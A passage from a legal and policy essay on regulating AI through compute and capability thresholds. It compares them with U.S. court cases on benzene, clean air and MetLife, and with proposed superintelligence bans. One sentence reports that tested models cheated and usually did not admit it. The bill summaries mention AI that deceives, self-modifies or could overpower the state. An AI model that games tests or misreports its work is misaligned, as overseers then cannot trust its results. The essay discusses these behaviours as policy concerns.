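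The group also changes while the rule stays the same. In February 2025, no known model had crossed 10^26 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose largest run was an eighth of the limit would reach it in 18 months. A judge might have found in early 2025 that the ban burdened nobody, but could find in 2027 that it burdened dozens of companies. The statute would therefore have to specify whether a company can challenge a rule again once the rule's burden has grown.

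A broad rule can also affect people its drafters didn't have in mind. CubCloud's chief executive believes that Missoula was trying to restrict much larger data centers, and agrees that those should face strict rules, according to MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026). One small firm hardly matters if the judge counts every data center the city hoped to keep out, but CubCloud may be most of the group if the judge counts only local companies that already operate there. A statute could let a company like CubCloud seek an exemption for itself without invalidating the whole ordinance.

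### How much is substantial?

*Casey* set no numerical threshold for delay or added cost, but a statute on AI could. For example, it could define a substantial obstacle as anything that prevents the protected activity, delays it by more than 90 days, or raises its cost by more than 10%.

Those figures are arbitrary, though 10% is close to the 9.2% rise in costs that the pork producers expected. A numerical line would spare judges from guessing but have the usual faults of a fixed line.

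Measuring a rule's burden as a percentage requires an estimate of training costs. By Heim and Koessler's numbers, 10^26 operations would take about 88 million hours on an Nvidia A100 at full theoretical speed, or roughly 147 to 442 million hours at realistic speeds. Assuming each chip rents for $1 an hour, the run would cost about $150 million to $440 million. Newer chips do more work for the money, which would lower the cost, but staff, data and failed experiments would raise it. At the lower figure, a rule could add as much as $15 million before it reached the 10% line.

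Compliance costs are harder to estimate. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. A judge who needs to know what an audit costs would learn little from it.

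The way a judge measures the burden also determines whether the value of innovation counts. In an earlier example, holding back the antibiotics model for 45 days led to 10 deaths on average. A judge who measures the burden in days would record 45 days, the same as for a model that writes advertisements. A judge who measures it by what the public loses would record 10 deaths, and so would be more protective of useful models. Neither judge would be balancing, because neither would consider the model's risks. Someone applying a capability threshold, by contrast, considers a model's danger but not its usefulness.

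### Four limits on the same company

Suppose Congress considers four measures for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The mildest would require them to publish a safety framework. If writing and updating the framework takes $1 million of staff time a year, that is at most 0.2% of a developer's revenue and less than 1% of the cost of a $150 million training run. Large developers in California already have to publish one, so the extra cost may be close to zero. The requirement is clearly not a substantial obstacle, so a judge could uphold it without deciding whether safety frameworks improve safety.

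*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that duties such as registering a large model often have no substantial downside, whereas limits on how companies may deploy models need careful cost-benefit analysis. The substantial-obstacle standard makes a similar distinction, but under it a judge would strike down a severe limit on deployment without doing that analysis.

A company could still claim that a duty to publish violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that a law requiring developers to describe their training data probably doesn't. The judge treated the descriptions as commercial speech that helps customers choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI, which also brought that case, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit (Jenner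 & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Perault and Ramaswamy note that the Ninth Circuit has ruled against disclosure laws for social media companies.

A 30-day government review before release is a delay well within the 90-day limit, and the delay may be shorter if the government tests the model while the company finishes its own tests. The review also wouldn't make releases less frequent. A company that would have released a model every four months would still do so, with each release a month later. But if foreign rivals don't have to wait, the company would always be a month behind where it would have been.

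The real delay could be much longer than the legal one, as it was in Pennsylvania. Suppose 15 models a year need a review, and the government has one team that reviews them one at a time and can finish about 12 a year. The backlog would grow by three models a year. After two years, six models would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 180 days for its review to start. The same rule that began as a modest delay would then be a substantial obstacle. Congress could prevent this by letting a company release its model on day 31 if the government hasn't objected.

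The government's powers after the review matter even more. If it can only give advice, the burden is a 30-day delay. If it can refuse permission, the review is a licensing requirement, and a company that is refused cannot go ahead with the release at all.

Cost is the main issue for a yearly outside assessment. If the assessment costs $5 million, that is at most 1% of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million or more, and about 3% of the cost of a $150 million training run. The same assessment would take half the total budget of a $10 million start-up, so the requirement survives the substantial-obstacle test largely because it exempts small companies. If a legislature removed the exemption, it would need a cheaper assessment for those companies.

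Like the Texas clinic law, the assessment requirement could also fail the standard because people can't get an approval they need. If a developer may not release models without an assessor's report, and the country's three qualified assessors are fully booked, the rule stops developers who are willing to comply. A company that called one assessor and gave up would still lose its challenge, because the rule wouldn't have caused its problem.

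The ban on training above 10^26 operations is the only measure of the four that would probably fall.

| Measure | Main burden | Likely result | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time | Stands | Having to reveal valuable secrets |
| 30-day review before release | Delay | Stands | A backlog, or a power to refuse |
| Yearly outside assessment | Cost | Stands for large developers | Too few assessors |
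| Ban on training above 10^26 | Prevention | Falls | Counting all developers, or accepting smaller models as a substitute |

These results might please someone who favors light regulation, because governments could collect plenty of information about AI but couldn't stop it. But someone who thinks advanced AI might kill a great many people would notice that no part of the test depends on whether that is true.

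### A pointless rule stands and a vital one falls

A state could require every large developer to print its safety framework and send a copy to each public library. Even if this cost each company $100,000 a year and nobody read the copies, the rule would stand because its burden is tiny, like that of the useless health questionnaire in the abortion example.

One such rule is worth tolerating to keep judges out of policy, but rules accumulate. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Suppose 40 states each require a slightly different safety report that raises costs by 0.5%. Each law is far below the 10% line, but together they raise costs by 20%. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned in December that inconsistent rules might lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance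 is too hard.

A judge could add the burdens together, but would then have to choose which laws to strike down. Striking down the newest ones would spare the judge from considering benefits, but it would favor whichever states acted first, even if their laws were the worst. Striking down the least useful ones would require comparing benefits. Congress can solve this problem more easily than a court by replacing the 40 reports with one, which is the best argument for a national standard. That standard need not be weak. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who debated Schruers, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

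The opposite failure is more serious. Suppose there is excellent evidence that each model trained above 10^27 operations has a 5% chance of helping to start a pandemic that kills a million people, and no known safeguard reduces that risk. That is an average of 50,000 deaths per model. Ten companies plan to train such a model, and Congress passes a ban that stops all ten. Under the substantial-obstacle standard, a judge who counts those ten companies has to strike down the ban, however many lives it would save.

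Under a balancing test, a court would uphold the ban unless the models were extraordinarily valuable. It would also uphold the ban under Montana's test, since preventing a pandemic is surely a compelling interest and the ban is necessary. Advocates of the right to compute wanted to restrain regulators, but in this case their test would give a government more freedom than the substantial-obstacle standard.

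### An exception for grave harm

*Casey*'s standard applied only until the fetus could survive outside the womb. After that point, a state could ban most abortions, however great an obstacle the ban was. An AI law could make a similar exception and stop protecting a model once it crossed a capability threshold, such as significantly helping people make biological weapons. If a judge found that the model had crossed the threshold, the judge would uphold any reasonable limit on it without comparing benefits and harms.

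This exception works better for release than for training, because a ban on training has to apply before there is a model to test. The government would have to rely on a forecast or on compute. The exception may also remove too much protection. For a model above the threshold, a court would uphold a five-year wait for a licence even if three months was enough to make the model safe, because the court would no longer consider the burden.

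Congress could instead define grave harm by its probability and severity. If the exception covered any risk above one in 1,000 of killing more than 50 people, a judge could again apply it without weighing. But the exception would cover a one-in-900 chance of killing 60 people (fewer than 0.1 expected deaths) and exclude a one-in-2,000 chance of killing a million (500 expected deaths). A limit on expected deaths would avoid that result, if someone could estimate them reliably.

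The two standards could also be combined. A rule that creates no substantial obstacle would stand, and a rule that creates one would have to pass Montana's test. American law on religious freedom has roughly this structure. The combined standard would fix both of Montana's extremes, since a city wouldn't need a compelling reason for a trivial fee and Congress could still ban a model likely to cause a pandemic.

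On its face, this combination doesn't involve balancing either. The government has to show that its goal is important enough and that no milder rule would achieve it, and neither requires comparing anything with the benefits of AI. But milder rules usually achieve a little less. Suppose a ban would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% and cost the public $20 billion in lost benefits, while outside assessments with strong safeguards would cut the chance to 0.2% and cost $1 billion.

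If Congress has said that the chance of catastrophe must stay below 0.3%, the assessments are enough and the judge strikes down the ban. If the limit is 0.15%, only the ban is enough, so the judge upholds it. In both cases the judge can decide without considering the $20 billion cost. But if Congress has only declared that preventing catastrophe is a compelling interest, the judge has to decide whether reducing the chance by another 0.1 percentage point is worth another $19 billion. That is a balancing test, even if the statute calls it something else. The judge also has to balance if the exception requires a greater danger to justify a heavier burden, which many people would find reasonable.

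The burden of proof could matter more than any of this wording. Montana requires a government to show that a restriction is "demonstrably" necessary. Fraud happens every day, so a government can cite past cases of it, but it has none to cite for a disaster that has never happened. If the government must prove the danger, an exception for unprecedented harm might never apply, whereas if the company must disprove it, a fairly far-fetched danger could be enough to stop a model.

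## What has happened to threshold rules in other regulated fields?

A government that must prove a danger before regulating it may struggle to regulate new dangers. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, tried to avoid this problem by making industry prove safety instead. Benzene, a chemical found in motor fuel and many solvents, causes leukemia at high concentrations. In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had very little evidence of what benzene did at 10 parts per million or below, so it relied on its policy for anything that causes cancer. Under that policy, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

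The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the new limit. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote in the main opinion of *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that a "safe" workplace doesn't have to be free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a "significant" risk to workers' health.

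### How much risk is significant?

Stevens declined to put a number on "significant" but gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and OSHA could choose where in that range to draw the line.

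An industry witness had estimated that benzene at the old limit would kill at most two workers every six years out of about 30,000. Over a 45-year career that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is much closer to the gasoline example than to the water example. OSHA rejected this estimate and offered none of its own. It might have won if it had accepted the estimate and explained why the risk was significant.

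The main opinion left open whether OSHA would also have to weigh costs against benefits after finding a significant risk, a question that could have decided the benzene limit. OSHA expected the new rule to cost employers about $34 million a year, on top of $266 million for new equipment and some large first-year expenses. If the industry witness was right, the rule would save at most one life every three years, and the yearly expenses alone would exceed $100 million per life saved.

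The Court answered the question a year later, in a case about cotton dust, which causes a serious lung disease. The law told OSHA to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". Justice Brennan (1981), in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, concluded that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and had put workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection was achievable. OSHA had limited dust in yarn mills to 200 micrograms per cubic meter, and expected 13% of the workers to get at least a mild form of the disease, compared with 25% under the industry's proposed limit of 500 micrograms. OSHA didn't have to consider whether that difference was worth the cost. OSHA also rejected a union proposal of 100 micrograms, because the industry lacked the technology to meet it.

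OSHA is therefore bound by two thresholds. It can't act unless the risk is significant, and it can't require more than is feasible. Cost matters only when it is large enough to threaten a whole industry.

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) lowered the limit to 1 part per million, the same figure the Court had rejected, but by then the agency had an estimate of the risk. AIHA's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) reports that OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit, ten times the risk in the gasoline example, and went no lower because it didn't think industry could meet a lower limit.

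The delay lasted more than nine years, and the finding that the Court required has stopped other rules. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, OSHA decided in 1985 not to limit dust in cottonseed mills because it found too little evidence of a significant risk, although the medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health.

### Keeping costs out of clean air

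The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common pollutants at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". It does not require the limits to be feasible. When the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and particles in 1997, companies and several states argued that it should have considered the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the instruction concerned health alone, and that Congress would not have used a modest word like "requisite" to grant a power as important as considering cost.

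The challengers' best argument was that costs can damage health too. A very strict limit might close factories and impoverish their workers, some of whom would become ill. Scalia agreed that this could happen but replied that Congress had dealt with it in other parts of the Act. Once the EPA has set a limit, each state decides which polluters must cut their emissions and can consider cost in doing so. As first written, the Act also let the EPA postpone the deadline for a plant whose operation was essential to public health. Congress gave places slightly over the ozone limit three years to comply and the most polluted places 20 years.

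The EPA thus sets the limit without weighing costs, but others weigh them when deciding who must comply and how soon. If a city has 20 years to meet a limit, its residents can breathe unsafe air for that long, however strict the limit is.

It is also unclear how anyone could choose these limits by considering health alone, because ozone does some harm at any concentration above zero. Suppose 100 people a year would die under a limit of 60 parts per billion, 40 under a limit of 50, and 15 under a limit of 40. An official who picks 50 has accepted 40 deaths a year, and it is hard to see why they would do so if a lower limit would cost nothing.

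The challengers suspected that the EPA was secretly considering costs. Scalia answered that a court would have grounds to throw out the limits if anyone could prove it. Cost is therefore an excluded reason in Raz's sense, but judges will enforce the exclusion only when there is evidence that officials considered cost.

### Buying a Ferrari

A different part of the same Act covers hazardous pollutants such as mercury. The EPA must regulate any factory that emits more than 10 tons of one of these pollutants a year, or 25 tons of several combined, and cost plays no part in that decision. But Congress told the EPA to regulate power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

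The EPA found it "appropriate" to regulate hazardous pollutants from power plants without considering cost. It estimated that the rules would cost the plants $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits it could measure from cutting those pollutants were worth only $4 million to $6 million. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the agency had to consider cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good.

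The Court didn't require the EPA to put a dollar value on everything, so the agency could still weigh costs fairly loosely. The figures were also less lopsided than they looked, because the same controls would reduce other pollutants, which brought the measurable benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The Court didn't decide whether the EPA could count these side benefits, even though the rule's measurable benefits far exceed its costs only if they are included. The FRONTIER Act's definition of adequate mitigation leaves a similar question open.

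Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the EPA had considered cost at almost every later stage. It had sorted power plants into groups with similar technology and required each plant to match the cleanest 12% of its group. Those plants were businesses, so they had presumably reached that level at a price they could afford. Scalia compared this to deciding to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price, because you will think about it when choosing the sound system. He also pointed out that once the EPA decides to regulate, this minimum standard applies whatever it costs.

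Kagan agreed that an agency normally has to consider cost at some point, unless Congress has told it not to. The two sides disagreed about whether the agency could leave that until later.

A standard based on the cleanest 12% changes automatically as the leaders improve, and regulators can apply it without weighing anything. A similar standard for AI safeguards could depend on a single company. If ten companies are training the most advanced models, 12% of them is about one company, and that company could lower everyone's standard by doing less.

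### A designation without a price

*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) extended the requirement to consider cost. A federal law let the council, a group of financial regulators, designate a company for stricter supervision if its financial distress could threaten US financial stability. The council designated MetLife, a large insurer, which sued.

The council argued that the cost to MetLife of stricter supervision was irrelevant to whether the company's failure would endanger everyone else. This seems logically right, since being expensive to supervise doesn't make a company less dangerous. But Rosemary Collyer, a federal trial judge in Washington, cancelled the designation. According to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, she applied the reasoning of the power plant case and held that the council couldn't know whether the designation would do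 significantly more harm than good if it didn't know the cost.

The decision surprised some people because designation only selected MetLife for closer supervision and didn't stop it from selling insurance. The Treasury Secretary, Jack Lew, objected that the judge was demanding a cost-benefit analysis the law didn't require, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2016). The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view, which other judges don't have to follow.

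Collyer's other reason may be easier to defend. The council had published guidance on how it would make these decisions and then departed from it without admitting that it had. In particular, the opinion article argued, the council considered how much damage MetLife's failure would do but not how likely MetLife was to fail. Koessler and colleagues noticed a similar gap in AI companies' capability thresholds.

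An agency may reinterpret its own threshold, but it has to explain why, and a court can review the explanation. Anthropic gave reasons when it decided not to read its threshold for new biological weapons literally, but no court could have required it to give them.

### When the number stops fitting

Writing a number into a statute prevents some of these disputes. The Clean Air Act requires a new plant to get a permit if it could emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", depending on the type of plant, so no official has to decide whether regulating the plant is "appropriate".

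Those numbers worked well for pollutants like soot, because only large plants emit hundreds of tons of them. But burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than soot. Once the EPA began to treat greenhouse gases as pollutants, the same 100-ton threshold would have covered a huge number of much smaller buildings and businesses. The agency recognized that it couldn't process that many permits, so it announced a threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases, up to a thousand times the figure Congress had written.

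In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the EPA change the 100-ton permit threshold for greenhouse gases, but it didn't enforce that threshold either. Congress had designed the permits for "a relative handful of large sources", as ELR's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014) puts it, and covering smaller sources would have defeated that purpose. The Court therefore held that greenhouse gases alone couldn't trigger the permit requirement.

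The Court read "any air pollutant" as meaning less than "any" because the literal reading gave an absurd result, which is a little like Schauer's restaurant manager letting in the guide dog. But the Court wouldn't let the agency replace one number with another.

The decision did not leave a large gap in the law, because most of the biggest polluters already needed permits for other pollutants, and the Court let the EPA require those plants to control their greenhouse gases too. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* argued that the decision would have little practical effect. By contrast, if a compute threshold became unworkable and a court narrowed it, the models no longer covered might not be subject to any other AI safety rule.

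A compute threshold could conceivably become this over-inclusive. A threshold of 10^26 operations that covers a few dozen models today might cover thousands if training becomes cheap enough. An agency that could review only 20 models a year would be tempted to announce that it would enforce the law only above 10^28. Under the greenhouse gas decision, a federal agency couldn't do that unless Congress had given it the power to change the threshold.

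### Presumed gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) combines fixed numbers with some room for judgment. It imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large online platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- It had at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same platform service in at least three EU countries.
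- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It has had that many users in each of the last three years.

A company can rebut the presumption, as a developer can under the EU's AI Act, but the law firm Stibbe says it needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds if it has the same kind of power over a market.

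The preamble to the European Union's text narrows the rebuttal further. A company can't escape designation by showing that its conduct makes the market more efficient, because efficiency has no bearing on whether it is a gatekeeper. The American council made much the same argument about MetLife and lost, but European legislators wrote the argument into the text itself.

The exception is narrow, but some services have qualified for it. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser weren't important gateways, even though all three had enough users to meet the threshold. It considered how businesses use email and browsers, without asking whether regulation would be worth the cost.

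After designation, the Commission may consider the cost of a duty only if exceptional circumstances outside the gatekeeper's control mean that complying would threaten the viability of its EU business. It may then suspend the duty.

The three-year condition makes sense for market power, which is worrying mainly when it lasts, but it would suit AI poorly. A model that was dangerous because it was ahead of everyone's defenses will probably be outdated after three years.

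### Who draws the line, and who can move it

| Field | The line | Who can change it | Where costs come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | A significant risk | OSHA, if it has evidence | Only if a limit isn't feasible |
| Air quality | The level "requisite" for health | EPA, which must review it every five years | State plans and deadlines |
| Power plants | "Appropriate and necessary" | Congress | Before the decision to regulate, and later |
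| MetLife | A threat to financial stability | Congress; the council can revise its guidance if it explains why | Before designation, according to one judge |
| Greenhouse gases | 100 or 250 tons a year | Congress | When officials choose a plant's controls |
| Gatekeepers | Revenue, market value and users | EU legislators | Only if a duty threatens the company's viability |

The wording of the statute explains most of the differences in the last column. The Court excluded cost from consideration when Congress named a single goal, such as protecting health, but included it when Congress used a broad word like "appropriate". The same justice wrote both opinions about the same Act, so the different results don't simply reflect different judges' views of regulation.

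Legislators who want an AI threshold to work without any weighing should therefore avoid words like "appropriate", but the MetLife case suggests this may not be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would challenge a final suspension order in the same federal court that heard MetLife's case. Its lawyers would surely argue that the government can't know whether a suspension is reasonable without considering the model's benefits. Legislators could answer most of that argument by adding one sentence to the statute that excludes benefits from the decision.

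When the legislature sets the number, companies have even less to argue about, because they can't complain that an agency ignored the cost when no agency used its judgment. But only the legislature can change the number when it no longer fits, and legislatures are slow. The 100-ton threshold, for example, dates from the 1970s.

An agency can usually move faster, though the benzene limit took more than nine years. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier examples, it falls by a factor of almost 20,000 in nine years, so even a sensible threshold would be useless by the end of such a dispute. For AI, it would make more sense to let an agency change the threshold quickly and let companies sue while the new one is in force. The law would also have to specify which reasons the agency may consider, or each update would restart the argument about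 innovation and risk.

The five-year reviews of air-quality limits are a more encouraging example, because they require the agency to reconsider the limits even when nobody is pushing for a change. But five years would be a very long time between reviews of an AI threshold.

### Fields with something to count

Regulators in most of these fields could measure the harm. OSHA had a study of about 600 workers that found seven more leukemia deaths over 25 years than expected. For cotton dust, it had data showing that lung disease rose steadily with dust levels in the air, so it could predict the effect of each limit. European officials can count a platform's users. No one has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics.

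The MetLife case is a closer comparison. The council was trying to predict a rare disaster at one unusual company, with few past cases to learn from, and it lost partly because it hadn't assessed how likely the disaster was. An AI agency would have the same difficulty, and companies would have the same incentive to sue.

Part of the benzene opinion helps AI regulators. Stevens wrote that OSHA didn't have to wait for deaths or reach anything like scientific certainty, and that it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. Many reputable scientists think advanced AI could be catastrophic, although others disagree.

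The opinion also approved of monitoring workers exposed to less benzene than the limit allowed, so that OSHA would learn if the limit was too high. Reporting duties for AI developers could provide some similar evidence. They would work better for frequent small harms, such as fraud, than for a disaster that might happen only once, such as an engineered pandemic, because a regulator needs early cases to learn from, like the first few leukemia cases among benzene workers.

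The harder problem is the burden of proof. OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have a 5% chance of starting a pandemic. The overall chance of a pandemic is then 1.5%, 15 times the risk in the gasoline example. But the model is probably harmless, so a judge could find that the government hadn't met its burden. Another judge might treat the 1.5% as the risk and uphold the rule.

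More research could eventually settle whether benzene was dangerous at 10 parts per million, and the harm from waiting was a limited number of deaths. With AI, the first conclusive evidence of danger might be a catastrophe. A statute could address this by requiring the agency to base its decision on the overall probability of disaster, taking into account its own uncertainty about whether the danger is real. The agency would then have to estimate that probability, and experts still disagree widely about it.

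## Can a ban on the most capable systems be justified without weighing its costs?

Experts disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a disaster, but some people think a government can ban superintelligence without waiting for them to agree. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work. Proponents of this view argue that if such a system might kill everyone, the benefits it might bring first, such as new antibiotics, don't matter.

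### What the proposals would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the House and Senate versions were both in committee after the November elections.

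A developer can easily tell in advance whether the pause covers a model. The definition of superintelligence is much harder to apply. Suppose evaluators test a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats the average adult at 85 of them but the best human expert at only 30. Whether the model is superintelligent depends on which humans the definition uses for comparison.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published three weeks before the bill, Sanders and Casar used a wider definition, which covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equalled the average adult at 40 out of 100 tasks might have qualified. They then narrowed the definition to systems that exceed human performance across most domains, as their press release shows (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar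 Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). Under either definition, a developer can test whether a model is covered only after training it, and by then may already have broken the law.

Nobody can safely run a conclusive test of whether a system could disempower humanity. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are easier to look for. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

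Read literally, those words could cover models that people already use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated some of their models as able to help novices with biological weapons, and all five models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests cheated and usually didn't admit it. An official would have to decide how much help or deceit is enough to count.

The British bill defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. ControlAI, a nonprofit, wrote the bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September. Bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and the government won't back this one (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

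An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq (2026) quotes the same definition from the bill that Sobel introduced. Whether a system meets this definition depends partly on how well those institutions are defended. A system that could defeat the government's badly protected computers this year might not count as superintelligent next year, once the government had secured them.

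The draft deals with this uncertainty by making it a crime to take the risk. A person who recklessly disregards a substantial risk of developing such a system could go to prison for life, even if the system never exists. A court would presume a substantial risk if the person's work had materially improved a model's ability to attack computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it meaningful. A developer may learn only after training a model that the improvement was material, so the draft also requires a scheme for reporting accidents, which would protect people who had taken the prescribed precautions.

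Other proposals avoid these problems by limiting compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty led by the US and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but no company could repeat GPT-4's training run, which used about 20 times the limit.

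The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 16 of them would need five years to reach 10^24 operations but only about 18 days to reach 10^22. A secret project on that scale couldn't realistically reach the banned level, but it could easily do training that would require approval.

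| Proposal | What it would stop | Can a developer tell beforehand? | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill, permanent ban | Systems that exceed humans in most domains or could disempower humanity, and some precursors | Not reliably | If Congress repeals it |
| US bill, pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Yes | When the new department is staffed and has set rules |
| UK draft | Systems that could overpower the state, and reckless work that might lead to them | Not reliably | If Parliament repeals it |
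| Draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Yes, for training | When superintelligence can be developed safely |

### The case for not weighing

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would deprive people of useful AI, end the US lead, and hurt companies and financial markets, and that it might give some authoritarian governments more power. They consider it worthwhile because they think racing towards superintelligence is even riskier. This argument weighs the harms of a halt against the risks of racing, but they also say that a 10% chance of extinction is simply unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

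One reason to treat extinction differently is that nobody can undo it, while a legislature can repeal a mistaken ban. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. The average result is a net harm of 10 units. Now suppose a ten-year halt does 20 units of harm but lets researchers find out which outcome to expect. By building the system only if it proved safe, people would gain an average of 90 − 20 = 70 units, which is better than either building it now or never building it.

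Irreversibility can be a strong reason to wait, but only if researchers will learn something in the meantime. If they learn nothing in ten years, the halt loses 20 units and gains nothing. Waiting also does some irreversible harm. About 60 million people die each year, and a cure that arrives ten years late can't help those who have already died.

A second reason is that nobody can calculate the chance of extinction the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. But supporters of a halt still rely on estimates. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything. If everyone thought the chance was one in a trillion,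 hardly anyone would support a ban, so the argument depends on the probability being above some minimum, even though it doesn't require a precise figure.

Tests also can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that this makes compute a better trigger for a pause than capability tests. They propose that an expert panel revise the compute limit as training becomes more efficient, using broad tests of ability as a guide. If a new model matched an older one with half the compute, the panel might halve the limit.

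This is a good reason to prefer a compute threshold, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be. A model trained with just under 10^25 operations might also have unknown dangers. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they cautiously chose 10^24. The same reasoning would support 10^23, then 10^22, and eventually a ban on all training. Stopping before that requires judging that the models still allowed are worth their risk.

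### Choosing the least bad worst case

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, supported the American bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). His reasoning is close to maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who follows maximin needs to rank the worst outcomes but doesn't need to know how likely they are or how good the best outcomes would be.

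| Option | If superintelligence would be safe | If it would be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | Cures and great wealth | Extinction |
| Enforce a ban worldwide | People miss the cures and wealth | People survive |
| Ban it in one country | Cures and wealth may come from abroad | Extinction, if another country builds it |

Maximin favors the worldwide ban, but it gives no reason to prefer a ban in one country to building the system, because the worst outcome of both is extinction. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Those six months could be valuable or lead to a treaty, but taking that into account requires considering how likely each outcome is, which maximin doesn't do. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the government to pursue international agreements, but its ban and pause would take effect whether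 or not any were reached.

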